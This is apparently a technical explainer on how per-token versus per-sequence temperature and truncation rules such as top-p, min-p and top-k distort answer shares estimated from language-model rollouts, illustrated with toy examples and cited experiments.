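Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that per-token and per-sequence temperature differ by comparing the weight each gives to the next token. Per-token temperature sums the probabilities of all paths through a token and then raises the total to the power α, while per-sequence temperature raises each path's probability to that power before summing. In the toy example, where α = 2, the weight of *a* is (0.33 + 0.27)² = 0.36 per token and 0.33² + 0.27² = 0.1818 per sequence. Only one path runs through *b*, so its weight is 0.16 under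 both methods. The chance of choosing *a* is therefore 0.692 per token and 0.532 per sequence.

After *a* only one token remains, and both versions give X a probability of 0.599. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Scalable Power Sampling* that the two versions always give the same probabilities for the final token, because no text follows it. The whole gap between 0.415 and 0.319 therefore comes from the choice between *a* and *b*.

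An example from Karan and Du shows that lowering the per-token temperature can make the most probable sequence less likely. Three two-token sequences have probabilities in the ratio 40 : 25 : 25. The most probable one begins with *a*, and the other two begin with *b*. At T = 1, the *a* sequence has a probability of 0.44. Applying T = 0.5 to each token lowers this to 0.39, because the two *b* sequences together make *b* the more probable first token, and cooling increases its share. Applying T = 0.5 to whole sequences instead raises the probability of the *a* sequence to 0.56.

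### How later uncertainty changes the odds

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give an exact formula for the gap between per-token and per-sequence temperature at any choice of next token. For a token v, define its concentration C(v) as

C(v) = Σ p(remaining text | v)^(1/T), summed over everything that could follow v

At T = 0.5, C(v) is the probability that two independent continuations after v match word for word. For any two candidate tokens v and w,

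odds of v over w, per sequence = odds of v over w, per token × C(v) / C(w)

Tomihari and Sato write C in terms of Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. In the toy example, C is 0.505 after *a* and 1 after *b*. The odds of *a* over *b* are 2.25 to 1 when temperature is applied to each token, and 2.25 × 0.505, or about 1.14 to 1, when it is applied to the whole sequence.

This factor can become very large over long texts. At T = 0.5, each later choice between two equally likely options halves C. If ten more such choices follow *a* than follow *b*, the extra choices divide the odds of *a* by 1,024 under per-sequence temperature, even if they affect only the wording. Under per-token temperature, they leave the odds unchanged.

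Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a separate paper also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that per-token and per-sequence temperature can produce almost disjoint distributions, even for texts of two tokens. In their construction, one first token has a single possible continuation, and a likelier first token has many equally probable ones. Suppose the likelier token is ten times as probable and has 10,000 continuations. The less likely token then has a probability of 0.09 at T = 1. At T = 0.5, its probability is 0.01 if temperature is applied to each token and 0.99 if it is applied to the whole sequence. If the first token determines the answer, the two methods give almost opposite estimates of the model's credence. Applying temperature to the answer probabilities gives the same result as applying it to each token here, because all 10,000 continuations lead to the same answer.

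These differences show up on real benchmarks. Karan and Du tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model solved 49.6 per cent with ordinary sampling, 69.0 per cent with low-temperature sampling and 74.8 per cent with approximate draws from the power distribution. Their program makes these draws by repeatedly picking a random position in a solution, regenerating the text from there, and accepting or rejecting the new version according to its probability. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

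Better accuracy on single draws does not make the answer shares more informative. Suppose three paths with probability 0.2 each lead to the right answer, and one path with probability 0.4 leads to a wrong one. The right answer has a share of 0.6 at T = 1 but only 0.16 under the power distribution with an exponent of 4, because the exponent applies to each path before the paths are summed by answer. Yang and colleagues partly attribute the failures they measured in majority voting to this effect. They compared votes among eight ordinary samples with votes among samples drawn with an exponent of 4, using three models and three benchmarks. Sharpening lowered the score in seven of the nine combinations, by up to 18.5 percentage points. In a representative case, the total probability of correct answers rose, but the probability of the strongest wrong answer rose more.

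### Which answers gain at lower temperatures

For small changes around T = 1, the path formula gives an exact condition for an answer to gain under per-token temperature. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. The entropy at that point is the average surprisal of the tokens the model might draw there. Give each path a score:

score(path) = Σ (entropy − surprisal), summed over the tokens in the path

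A token likelier than the model's typical draw at that point adds to the score, and a less likely one subtracts from it. Differentiating the path formula, with the help of a lemma in Mattei and Loureiro on the derivative of the normaliser, gives

rate of change of A's share as 1/T increases = share of A × average score of the paths that end in A

Slightly lowering the temperature below 1 raises an answer's share if the average score of its paths, weighted by their T = 1 probabilities, is positive. The average across all answers' paths is zero, so some answers must lose share whenever others gain it.

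In the toy example, with natural logarithms, the path from *a* to X scores 0.25, and the paths that end in Y average −0.12. X's share at T = 1 is 0.33, so it should rise by 0.33 × 0.25, or about 0.083, per unit increase in 1/T. Going from T = 1 to T = 0.5 raises 1/T from 1 to 2, so a straight-line prediction gives X a share of 0.413, close to the true value of 0.415. A researcher who has T = 1 rollouts and full token probabilities can compute these scores without sampling more rollouts. In long chains the scores vary widely, so estimating the average takes many rollouts, and the straight-line prediction is accurate over a narrower range of temperatures.

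Small effects at individual tokens build up over a chain of reasoning. Suppose the model has made a mistake that leads to X, and at each of five later points it has a 0.2 probability of correcting the mistake and answering Y. At T = 1, X has a share of 0.8⁵, or 0.33, nearly the same as in the toy example. At T = 0.6, the probability of a correction at each point falls to 0.09, and X's share rises to 0.62. At T = 0.5, the probability is 0.06 and X's share is 0.74. Y is the majority answer at T = 1, but every path to it includes an unlikely token, which a lower temperature makes even less likely.

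By the same arithmetic, lowering the temperature can also favour the correct answer. If the model is reasoning correctly and has a 20 per cent chance of a slip at each of five steps, a lower temperature makes each slip less likely. The formula is the same for slips and corrections, so only experiments can establish which effect is larger for a given model and task.

Under per-token temperature, having many paths does not by itself reduce an answer's share. In the construction by Zhou and colleagues, the answer with 10,000 continuations gains share because a likely token leads to all of them. An answer loses share when its many paths begin with or pass through individually unlikely tokens.

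### Shared openings and alternative wordings

Because temperature is applied to each token rather than to whole answers, the wording of the answers can also change their shares. Shih and colleagues describe a model that chooses among three actions, "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", with a probability of 0.3 each. The remaining 0.1 goes to irrelevant replies, treated here as a single token. Two of the actions start with "tap", so that word has a probability of 0.6, while "close" has 0.3. At T = 0.5, "tap" rises to 0.78 and "close" falls to 0.20. Each tapping action then has a share of 0.39, about twice that of "close door", although all three started out equal.

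Alternative wordings have the opposite effect, since they divide an answer's probability among several tokens. *Maximum Likelihood Decoding with RNNs* (Stewart, 2016), published on the website of Stanford's natural language processing group, gives an early example. Suppose that people who are asked what day of the week it is say "I don't know" 30 per cent of the time and name each of the seven days 10 per cent of the time. A model trained on these replies would learn the same probabilities. Sampling at T = 0.5 squares each probability, giving 0.09 for "I don't know" and 0.01 for each day, and then rescales them to sum to 1. The share of "I don't know" rises to 56.25 per cent, and the combined share of the seven days falls from 70 to 43.75 per cent.

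If the replies are first grouped into knowing and not knowing, squaring the two shares (0.7 and 0.3) has the opposite effect and lowers "I don't know" to about 15 per cent. Stewart proposed a sampler with one temperature for choosing a category of meaning and another for choosing a word within it, but acknowledged that the training objective does not determine the categories. Per-answer temperature has the same weakness because it depends on the rule for deciding when two answers count as the same.

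Stewart also imagined replacing half the occurrences of "an" in the training text with an invented synonym, "zn", which would leave the text's meaning unchanged. Low temperatures would then favor "a" more strongly over each form, and words that begin with vowels could become much rarer in the output.

### When simple rescaling works

Answer shares can be converted directly from one temperature to another only when every draw follows the same reasoning and each answer is a single token. A forced answer to a multiple-choice question can meet both conditions, since the text is fixed and the model replies with one letter. Raising the shares at temperature T to the power T and normalising then gives the shares at T = 1, as long as truncation has not removed any candidates. In the earlier forced-answer example, taking square roots of the T = 0.5 shares, 0.69 and 0.31, and normalising recovers the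 original 0.6 and 0.4.

Even if the temperature applies only to the final token, changing it can reverse the ranking of the answers when the reasoning varies. Suppose the toy model draws *a* or *b* at T = 1 and then answers greedily. It answers X whenever it drew *a*, so X has a share of 0.6 and Y has 0.4. This reverses the overall ranking, although the ranking after *a* and the ranking after *b* are both unchanged. The answer shares are averages over different pieces of reasoning, and Mattei and Loureiro warn that such averages may not behave like the individual distributions.

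Applying the conversion to ordinary rollouts can therefore make an estimate worse. In the toy model, X has a share of 0.415 at T = 0.5. Taking square roots of the two answer shares and normalising changes X's share to 0.457, which is further from the true T = 1 value of 0.33.

No other formula that uses only the answer shares could solve this problem, because prefixes with almost identical shares at T = 1 can have very different shares at T = 0.5. If a prefix leads straight to a one-token answer, with X at 0.33 and Y at 0.67 at T = 1, the share of X at T = 0.5 is 0.195. It is 0.415 in the toy example and 0.74 in the example with five chances to notice a mistake, though both start from almost the same shares at T = 1.

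A researcher with full token probabilities could instead weight each rollout by its probability under the desired sampler divided by its probability under the sampler used. This is correct in principle but often unusable for long texts. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) calculated that when T = 1 samples are reweighted to represent the power distribution with an exponent of 4, chance alone makes the weights of two samples differ by a factor of around 10^16 after only 64 tokens. In their test, one of 16 samples received practically all the weight.

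### Sharpening by repeated draws

Per-answer temperature can be applied without token probabilities. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a suitable method, developed for a model that generates several tokens at once and provides no explicit probabilities for them. To sample at T = 1/n, the method draws n independent samples, accepts the result if all n are identical, and otherwise starts again. The chance that all n samples equal A is P(A)^n, so the accepted results follow the distribution with exponent n.

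We can apply the method to final answers in the toy example with n = 2. Two rollouts both end in X with probability 0.1089 and both end in Y with probability 0.4489. Among the pairs that agree, X has a share of 0.195, which is exactly the per-answer value at T = 0.5.

The program applies per-token temperature if it requires two draws of each next token to match, and per-sequence temperature if it requires two complete texts to match. But two long rollouts almost never match word for word. The rollouts must also be sampled at T = 1 without truncation for matching to sharpen the T = 1 distribution. Matching pairs drawn at a per-token temperature of 0.6 would give X a share of 0.28 instead of 0.195, because matching would sharpen the T = 0.6 shares.

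Shao and colleagues extend the method to temperatures whose inverse is not a whole number. At T = 0.6, the exponent is 1⅔. The program draws one candidate, then keeps drawing until another draw matches it. After the i-th failure to match, it gives up and starts again with probability ⅔ divided by i. It therefore accepts a candidate with probability equal to the candidate's own probability raised to the power ⅔, which supplies the fractional part of the exponent.

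For a whole-number exponent n, getting one accepted answer takes n / Σ P(A)^n rollouts on average, where the sum is over all answers. In the toy example this is about 3.6 rollouts for n = 2 and 19 for n = 4. To waste fewer draws, Shao and colleagues describe an approximation that counts every group of n matching answers in a batch. For n = 2, a batch of 33 X and 67 Y contains 528 matching pairs for X and 2,211 for Y, which gives X a share of 0.193. The approximation is slightly biased for small batches but approaches the exact value as the batch grows.

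*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* uses a related identity that avoids rejecting samples. For a whole-number exponent K, it draws K independent chains of reasoning and multiplies together the probability of the same answer after each chain. On average, this product equals the answer's share raised to the power K. The method approximates this calculation token by token, so it can sharpen the distribution over answers such as computer programs, which rarely match exactly.

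The per-answer version can be calculated directly from the T = 1 shares, so it adds no information about the model to what those shares already give. Applying it afresh at each prefix also breaks the martingale property. At T = 0.5, the per-answer share of X is 0.195 before the next token, 0.599 after *a*, and 0 after *b*. A base trace drawn at T = 1 reaches *a* with probability 0.6, so the expected next share is 0.359. The sharpened share therefore rises by 0.16 on average in a single step, although the T = 1 shares stay the same on average.

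## What top-p, top-k and min-p remove from the answer distribution

At any temperature above zero, every token keeps some probability. Top-p, top-k and min-p set the probability of the tokens they remove to zero, so no rollout can pass through those tokens. If every path to an answer passes through a removed token, the answer's share is zero however many rollouts the researcher draws.

Suppose a model continues its current argument with probability 0.96 and switches to a different one with probability 0.04. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 cuts the chance of a switch to about 0.5 per cent, so 1,000 rollouts should still contain about five switches. With top-p 0.95 at T = 1, the first branch reaches the 0.95 limit by itself, so the switch is never sampled. Reweighting the rollouts cannot recover it, because none of them contain a switch.

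The usual error bar does not show this, because the standard error of a proportion is zero when the count is zero. A more careful calculation gives an upper limit of about 3 per cent on the probability of an answer that appears in none of 100 rollouts. But that limit applies to the truncated sampler, and the answer's share of the untruncated T = 1 distribution could be far higher.

### At a single fork

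Top-k, top-p and min-p behave differently when only two tokens have appreciable probability. Top-k keeps both tokens for any k of 2 or more. Top-p 0.95 removes the less likely token if its probability is 5 per cent or less. Min-p 0.05 removes it if it is less than one-twentieth as likely as the other token, or below about 4.8 per cent.

These rules don't change the answer distribution if they keep both branches of every fork. The toy example has forks of 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.55 to 0.45, so all three settings leave the shares of X and Y at 0.33 and 0.67. A forced answer to a multiple-choice question is often a single fork between two letters. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04, top-p 0.95 removes the less likely letter, and every sample gives the other one.

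The rules also give different results when the probability is spread over many tokens. Suppose one token that continues the reasoning has a probability of 0.5, and 25 different words that would each start a check of the work have a probability of 0.02 each. Top-k 20 keeps 19 of those words, and the chance of a check falls from 0.5 to 0.43. Top-p 0.95 keeps 23, for a chance of 0.48. Min-p 0.05 removes every token with a probability below 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, including all 25 words, so the model never checks its work.

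### Along a chain

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, write any truncation rule as an allowed set of tokens and a normaliser Z, the total probability of that set. Multiplying over the tokens of a path gives

P_trunc(path) = p(path) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_n) if the rule allows every token, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a model reaches 20 forks in a row, each with a 96% branch and a 4% branch. At T = 1, the path that takes the 96% branch every time has a probability of 0.96²⁰, or about 0.44. Top-p 0.95 removes the 4% branch at each fork, so the sampler always takes that path. If the path ends in X and every departure from it ends in Y, the T = 1 shares are 0.44 for X and 0.56 for Y, but all the truncated rollouts end in X. If every departure also ends in X, truncation doesn't change the shares. The size of the error depends on where the removed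 branches lead, which can't be learned from the truncated rollouts.

A small change in a branch's probability near the cutoff can have a large effect on the sampled answers. Suppose the reasoning passes through 20 forks, each with one branch at 94% and another at 6%. Top-p 0.95 keeps both branches, so the path that takes the likelier branch every time is sampled at its true probability of 0.29. If the split at each fork is 96% to 4% instead, that path's true probability is 0.44, but top-p removes the 4% branch and the path is sampled every time. A researcher comparing two prefixes could mistake the jump from 0.29 to 1 for a large change in the model's confidence.

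Truncating during sampling also differs from drawing untruncated rollouts and discarding those that contain a removed token. Suppose the model starts with *a* with probability 0.6 or *b* with probability 0.4, and the rule removes 5 per cent of the probability at each of the 20 tokens after *a* but nothing after *b*. A truncated sampler still starts with *a* 60 per cent of the time. With discarding, only 36 per cent of the rollouts that start with *a* are kept, so 35 per cent of the remaining sample starts with *a*.

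Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, measured how quickly texts sampled under two truncation rules diverge. Nearly all such rules keep the top-ranked tokens down to some cutoff, so at any step one rule's allowed set contains the other's. If both rules use the same random draws, they produce identical text until a draw lands on a token that only one of them allows. Khanbayov and Kurban compared min-p 0.05 with top-p 0.95 at T = 1, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems. By 256 tokens, 73 per cent of the pairs had diverged, and by 1,024 tokens, 93.5 per cent had. The two settings have almost the same cutoff when only two tokens are plausible, so most of the divergence presumably came from places where many were.

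Different text often led to the same result. In one pair of solutions, the sampling rules chose different tokens at the ninth position, but both solutions reached the correct answer. Across eight pairs of settings, accuracy differed by at most about 2.4 percentage points. This is better evidence that benchmark scores are stable than that credences at a prefix are, because average accuracy can stay level while the answer shares for individual questions move in opposite directions. Many of the questions may also have had a settled answer from the start.

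Khanbayov and Kurban also prove that the chance of divergence limits how much two rules can differ on any outcome scored between 0 and 1, such as the share of rollouts that end in a given answer. For this bound to guarantee a difference of at most 0.1 over 1,024 tokens, the probabilities that the two rules retain must agree to within about 0.01 per cent per token on average. Pairs of rules matched for average retained probability missed this target by a factor of at least 130. The bound therefore rarely provides such a guarantee, and the effect of a truncation rule on an answer share usually has to be measured.

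Truncation causes a further problem when the base trace comes from a different sampler. Suppose the trace reaches a fork where one branch has probability 0.96 and leads to X, and the other has probability 0.04 and always leads to Y. The trace takes the second branch. Rollouts with top-p 0.95 give Y a share of 0 just before the fork and 1 just after it. Without truncation, at T = 1, the share rises from 0.04 to 1, which is a large but coherent change. Evidence cannot raise a rational credence from exactly 0, so the truncated estimates cannot describe an agent that updates rationally on its own reasoning.

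### Temperature first or truncation first

Many samplers apply a temperature below 1 before top-p. This raises the probability of the most likely branch, so that branch reaches the top-p limit sooner, and the two settings together remove branches that neither would remove alone.

Let q be the T = 1 probability of the less likely branch at a two-way fork. A temperature of 0.6 raises the odds of the likelier branch, (1 − q)/q, to the power 1/0.6. Top-p 0.95 then removes the other branch if the likelier one has a probability of at least 0.95, which means odds of at least 0.95/0.05 = 19. The condition is

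((1 − q)/q)^(1/0.6) ≥ 19

(1 − q)/q ≥ 19^0.6 ≈ 5.85

q ≤ 1/6.85 ≈ 0.146

This sampler therefore never takes a branch whose probability at T = 1 is below about 14.6 per cent, so a turn that the model would make one time in seven never appears in the rollouts. Over 20 forks of 86 to 14, the path that follows the more likely branch at every fork has a true probability of only 0.05, but the sampler takes it every time. For any temperature T and any p of at least 0.5, the cutoff is 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^T).

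Truncation can remove corrections entirely. Suppose the model in the earlier example, whose mistake leads to X, has ten chances to correct it and answer Y, each with a probability of 10 per cent. At T = 1, Y's share of the answers is 0.65. At T = 0.6 without truncation, the share falls to 0.22, which is misleadingly low but still shows that the model sometimes catches the mistake. Applying top-p 0.95 after temperature scaling lowers the share to 0.

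If the software truncates before it applies the temperature, the truncation rule uses the original probabilities. Top-p 0.95 then keeps the 10 per cent correction, but the temperature reduces its probability to 2.5 per cent. The table gives the probability below which truncation removes the less likely of two branches.

| Rule | T = 1 | T = 0.6, temperature first | T = 0.6, truncation first |
|---|---|---|---|
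| Top-k, k of 2 or more | never | never | never |
| Top-p 0.95 | 5% | 14.6% | 5% |
| Min-p 0.05 | 4.8% | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 9.1% | 20.1% | 9.1% |

La Rosa (2026) explains in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* that the order of temperature and truncation matters for top-p and min-p because both depend on the tokens' probabilities, which temperature changes. The order doesn't matter for top-k, which depends only on the tokens' ranking. Applying temperature first can remove more answers when T is below 1 and fewer when T is above 1. At T = 1.5, for example, applying temperature first raises the 4 per cent branch to about 11 per cent, so top-p 0.95 keeps it, while truncating first removes it.

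Widely used engines, the programs that run the models, apply these settings in different orders. Debian's *LLAMA-SERVER(1)*, the manual page for the server in the open-source engine llama.cpp, lists a default order with top-k, top-p and min-p before temperature. The documentation of vLLM, another open-source engine, puts temperature first, then min-p, then top-k and top-p. A researcher who sets T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95 in both therefore samples from two different distributions, and can reach a 10 per cent branch only in llama.cpp.

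The llama.cpp server also truncates by default, with top-k 40, top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05, so a user who changes only the temperature to 1 still samples under all three rules. In vLLM, the token probabilities that a user can request are by default those from before temperature and truncation. The user can therefore see when a token that the sampler could never draw had a substantial probability.

La Rosa applied top-p and min-p before and after temperature scaling on several small open models and found that the order changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. The two orders are identical at T = 1, so any difference there is noise. A small change in accuracy does not rule out a large change in the answer shares at a particular prefix.

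### Rules that respond less to temperature

Some newer rules are designed so that temperature doesn't affect which tokens survive. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) cuts the ranked list of tokens at its steepest drop. For each position i, the rule takes the gap between the logits of tokens i and i + 1, divides it by the range of all the logits, and divides again by i so that gaps near the top count for more. It cuts at the gap with the largest result and keeps the tokens above it. Dividing all the logits by the temperature T shrinks the gaps and the range equally, so the cut stays in the same place at every temperature. A fallback rule admits more tokens when the logits are nearly flat, and the method applies temperature only after truncating.

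Whether Min-k keeps the 4 per cent branch depends on the tokens below it. The first gap is a probability ratio of 24 to 1. The second gap counts for half as much, so it outweighs the first if the third token is less than 1/576 (1/24²) as likely as the second. Min-k therefore keeps the branch when all the other tokens have almost no probability, but may drop it when there are a few weak alternatives.

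The other rule, p-less, comes from *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025). It keeps every token whose probability is at least the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens, which is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. Tan and colleagues describe the token distribution as the model's "degree of belief" about the right next token, and the threshold as the minimum confidence a token should have.

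At a two-way fork, the less likely branch, with probability q, survives this threshold only if q ≥ q² + (1 − q)², which simplifies to q ≥ 0.5. The rule therefore keeps only the more likely branch unless the two are equally likely. In the toy example, it leaves only *a* and then X at every temperature, so X has a share of 1, as it does under greedy decoding.

With more than two options, p-less can keep different tokens at different temperatures, because it calculates its threshold after applying temperature. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the threshold at T = 1 is 0.385, so p-less keeps two tokens. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.53, 0.42 and 0.06 and the threshold rises to 0.45, so it keeps only one. Min-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature, so changing the temperature cannot bring back a branch it removes.

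### Whether the tail is an error

The best argument for truncation is that the removed probability was not part of the model's belief in the first place. Holtzman and colleagues called the tail of the distribution unreliable when they introduced top-p, and later work offers two possible explanations.

Hewitt and colleagues start from the infinite loss that a model risks in training if it gives any token zero probability. Putting a little probability on everything is safer. They treat the model's distribution as a mixture:

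model = λ × true distribution + (1 − λ) × smoothing distribution

Here λ is close to 1 and the smoothing distribution is nearly uniform over the vocabulary. Truncation is then "desmoothing", an attempt to recover the tokens that have nonzero probability under the true distribution. On this view, sampling at T = 1 without truncation sometimes draws tokens that have nonzero probability only because assigning them zero would risk infinite loss.

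If smoothing accounts for just 0.1 per cent of the probability at each token, 63 per cent of 1,000-token rollouts will contain at least one token sampled from it. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. Once it samples a word from the smoothing, it has no data on what follows, and its output turns into nonsense.

In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) identify a second source of error, the softmax bottleneck. A model calculates the logits for its whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers. In the small GPT-2 models they studied, about 700 to 1,200 numbers determine tens of thousands of logits. Such a model can produce only some of the possible distributions, so it gets some probabilities wrong if the true distribution is not one of them.

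Finlayson and colleagues prove that a high enough probability threshold removes every token whose true probability is zero. If the model always gives each token at least a fraction f of its true probability, a threshold of 1 − f is enough, so 0.05 is enough when f is 0.95. They note that thresholds also necessarily discard some genuine tokens, meaning those with a true probability above zero, and give examples in which GPT-2 ranks implausible tokens above plausible ones. Their alternative uses the structure of the model's output layer to work out which tokens must be genuine. In a three-token illustration, it rejects a token with a model probability of 0.33 and keeps one with 0.17.

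Neither explanation justifies removing the 4 per cent branch. In the smoothing model, a token outside the true distribution can have a probability of at most about (1 − λ) divided by the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that limit would be about 0.000004 even if smoothing made up 20 per cent of the distribution. A 4 per cent branch is 10,000 times as likely, and a 14.6 per cent branch is even more likely. Hewitt and colleagues make the same criticism of top-p. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p 0.95 removes "was" and other good continuations. The softmax bottleneck could produce an error as large as 4 per cent, but nothing in the argument shows that a particular 4 per cent branch is such an error.

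Human writing can help test how much of the tail is error. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran five open models over fiction, news and encyclopedia articles and counted how often a truncation rule would have removed the token the writer chose next. Writers chose removed tokens about as often as the models predicted, whereas they would have chosen them much less often if the tail were mostly error. Top-p 0.95 removed about 4 per cent of the probability and 4.7 per cent of the writers' choices, while top-p 0.9 removed about 8 and 8.8 per cent. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that agreement on average does not show that the models are calibrated, since errors on individual tokens can cancel out. The texts were also ordinary prose rather than reasoning.

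*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two groups of unlikely tokens in reasoning. Words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps" often open a new line of reasoning, while words such as "cost" and "fine" are out of place in a mathematical argument. Within the low-probability range, the useful words were more probable on average than the irrelevant ones. Huang and colleagues used this difference to protect the useful words during training, in most experiments by filtering out tokens with less than 2 per cent of the top token's probability. Top-p 0.95 can remove a "wait" with a probability of 4 per cent, but this filter would keep it.

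The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Smart, Not Hard*. They fed reference solutions to a small Qwen model and checked how often its first and second choices matched the next token. When the model gave its first choice a probability above 0.8, that choice was right 90.7 per cent of the time and the second choice 3.9 per cent. Removing every token with a probability below 5 per cent also raised an even smaller model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 38.6 to 46.7 per cent, using a majority vote over 32 samples at T = 1.

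These results support truncation as a way to get better answers, but the removed probability may still reflect belief. A well-calibrated model should have a credence of about 0.04 in a second choice that is right about 4 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues also find that a token's chance of being correct rises steadily with its probability. Someone who has to act may be wise to ignore an option they give a 4 per cent chance, but reporting that chance as zero would misstate their belief.

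A researcher who still wants to exclude smoothing can replace top-p with a low fixed probability floor. Hewitt and colleagues call this epsilon sampling and suggest floors as low as 0.0003. On the texts that Garcés Arias and colleagues used, that floor removed roughly 4 per cent of the probability, about as much as top-p 0.95. But it removes only tokens whose individual probabilities are below the floor, so at T = 1 it keeps both the 4 per cent and the 14 per cent branches.

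## What experiments found when temperature was varied

The formulas for temperature don't predict whether a given answer's share will rise or fall, so researchers have to repeat the same rollouts at several temperatures to find out. Few studies have done this and reported the answer shares. Most report only accuracy, which can stay the same while the shares change considerably.

### A sweep from T = 0.2 to T = 2

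*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* includes a temperature sweep of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained with reinforcement learning to forecast world events. The questions are open-ended, such as which court will hold a defendant's first hearing. The researchers drew 10 rollouts for each of 296 questions at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2, or 29,600 rollouts in all. Each rollout gave an answer and a stated probability that the answer was right. The modal share is the fraction of a question's rollouts that fall in its largest group of equivalent answers.

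| Average over 296 questions | T = 0.2 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Modal share | 65.9% | 30.1% |
| Distinct answers per question | 1.86 | 3.50 |
| Accuracy of single rollouts | about 37% | 32.8% |
| Stated confidence | about 50% | about 50% |
| Rollouts with a readable answer | 100% | 92% |

The modal share fell steadily across the whole range. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of 37 per cent up to T = 1.6, then dropped.

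The modal share averaged 66 per cent at T = 0.2 and 30 per cent at T = 2, although the model had the same evidence at both temperatures and stated about the same confidence. Treating the modal share as the model's credence in its leading answer would give very different estimates at the two temperatures. A modal share therefore means little without the temperature that produced it. Differences between questions at a single temperature may still be informative, because the sampler is the same for all of them.

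The accuracy of single rollouts equals the average share of rollouts that give the correct answer. That average hardly changed at temperatures up to T = 1.6, so the total share of wrong answers also hardly changed, but it was spread over more alternatives. The shares for individual questions may have changed more than the average.

The stated confidence is also hard to interpret as a credence, because each figure refers to the answer reached in its own rollout. If every distinct answer to a question had the average confidence of 0.5, the confidences would add up to about 0.93 at T = 0.2 and 1.75 at T = 2, although at most one of the answers can be right. The model tends to state a confidence of about 0.5 in the answer a rollout has reached, even when other rollouts have reached different answers. This fits Smolin and Wilder's suggestion that a belief can belong to a model together with a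 particular text.

The figures at T = 2 need some caution because they cannot all be based on the same count of rollouts. A question's most common answer must have at least as large a share as its correct answer, yet the average modal share is below the accuracy. Sorting ten rollouts into 3.5 groups on average would also put at least 35 per cent of them in the largest group, which is more than the reported share. Some rollouts probably count towards the total without belonging to any group. This doesn't explain the overall decline, which began at low temperatures, where every answer was readable.

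Small samples also inflate the modal share. If two answers each have a true share of 50 per cent, the more common one in a sample of ten rollouts has an average share of 62 per cent.

All these rollouts start from the question, before the model has written any reasoning. Temperature could matter less partway through a trace, because fewer choices remain and the answer may already be settled, but the sweep did not test this.

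### Rollouts from partial reasoning

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues compared rollouts from reasoning prefixes at T = 0.2 and T = 1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each question they sampled one base trace, cut it every 16 tokens, and drew 16 rollouts from each cut.

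They summarised the answer distributions with several measures. Effective support, the exponential of the entropy, is roughly the number of answers still in contention. It is 1 when one answer has all the probability and 2 when two answers share it equally. Movement is the average change in the distribution from one cut to the next. Commitment is the point from which one answer keeps a share of at least 0.8 until the end of the trace.

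On average, at T = 1, effective support was broader, the distribution moved more, and commitment came later. Temperature had less effect on how often the leading answer changed, and its effect on accuracy depended on the model.

Raising the temperature does not necessarily broaden support. In the toy example, effective support is 1.97 at T = 0.5 and 1.89 at T = 1, because lowering the temperature brings the shares of X and Y closer together. The experiment suggests that such cases are not typical for these models on these problems.

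However, the experiment changed the temperature of the base traces and the rollouts together. Traces sampled at T = 1 have different prefixes from traces sampled at T = 0.2, so some of the extra support may come from the prefixes rather than from the rollout temperature. An experimenter could separate the two effects by sampling traces at both temperatures and drawing rollouts from each trace at both temperatures.

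This study's default settings include top-p 0.9, which probably applied at both temperatures. If the software applied temperature first, as is usual, top-p removed the less likely branch of a two-way fork whenever that branch's probability before temperature was applied was below 10 per cent at T = 1, or below 39 per cent at T = 0.2. In that case, the rollouts at T = 0.2 were close to greedy, and part of the measured difference between the temperatures comes from truncation.

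With 16 rollouts per cut, estimates vary somewhat by chance alone. Two successive estimates would differ by about 0.13 on average if an answer's true share stayed at 0.67, and by about 0.06 if it stayed at 0.95. Broader distributions therefore seem to move more even when nothing changes. Chance also delays commitment, because the estimated share of an answer with a true share of 0.9 falls below the 0.8 threshold at about 7 per cent of cuts. The average for commitment excludes traces that never commit, and these may be more common at T = 1.

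Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues say their comparisons are only descriptive. They have one value per model, and a 95 per cent confidence interval based on four values extends about 1.6 standard deviations either side of the mean.

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, came closer to isolating the effect of rollout temperature by keeping the base traces at T = 0.1. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted 300 GSM8K problems, and Zhao sampled five completions after each step of each solution, at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. Zhao called a solution monotone if the entropy of its sampled answers never rose by more than a small tolerance from one step to the next. At each temperature, 70 to 74 per cent of solutions were monotone, and these were more accurate than the others by 14 to 23 percentage points. The accuracy gap showed no consistent trend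 with temperature.

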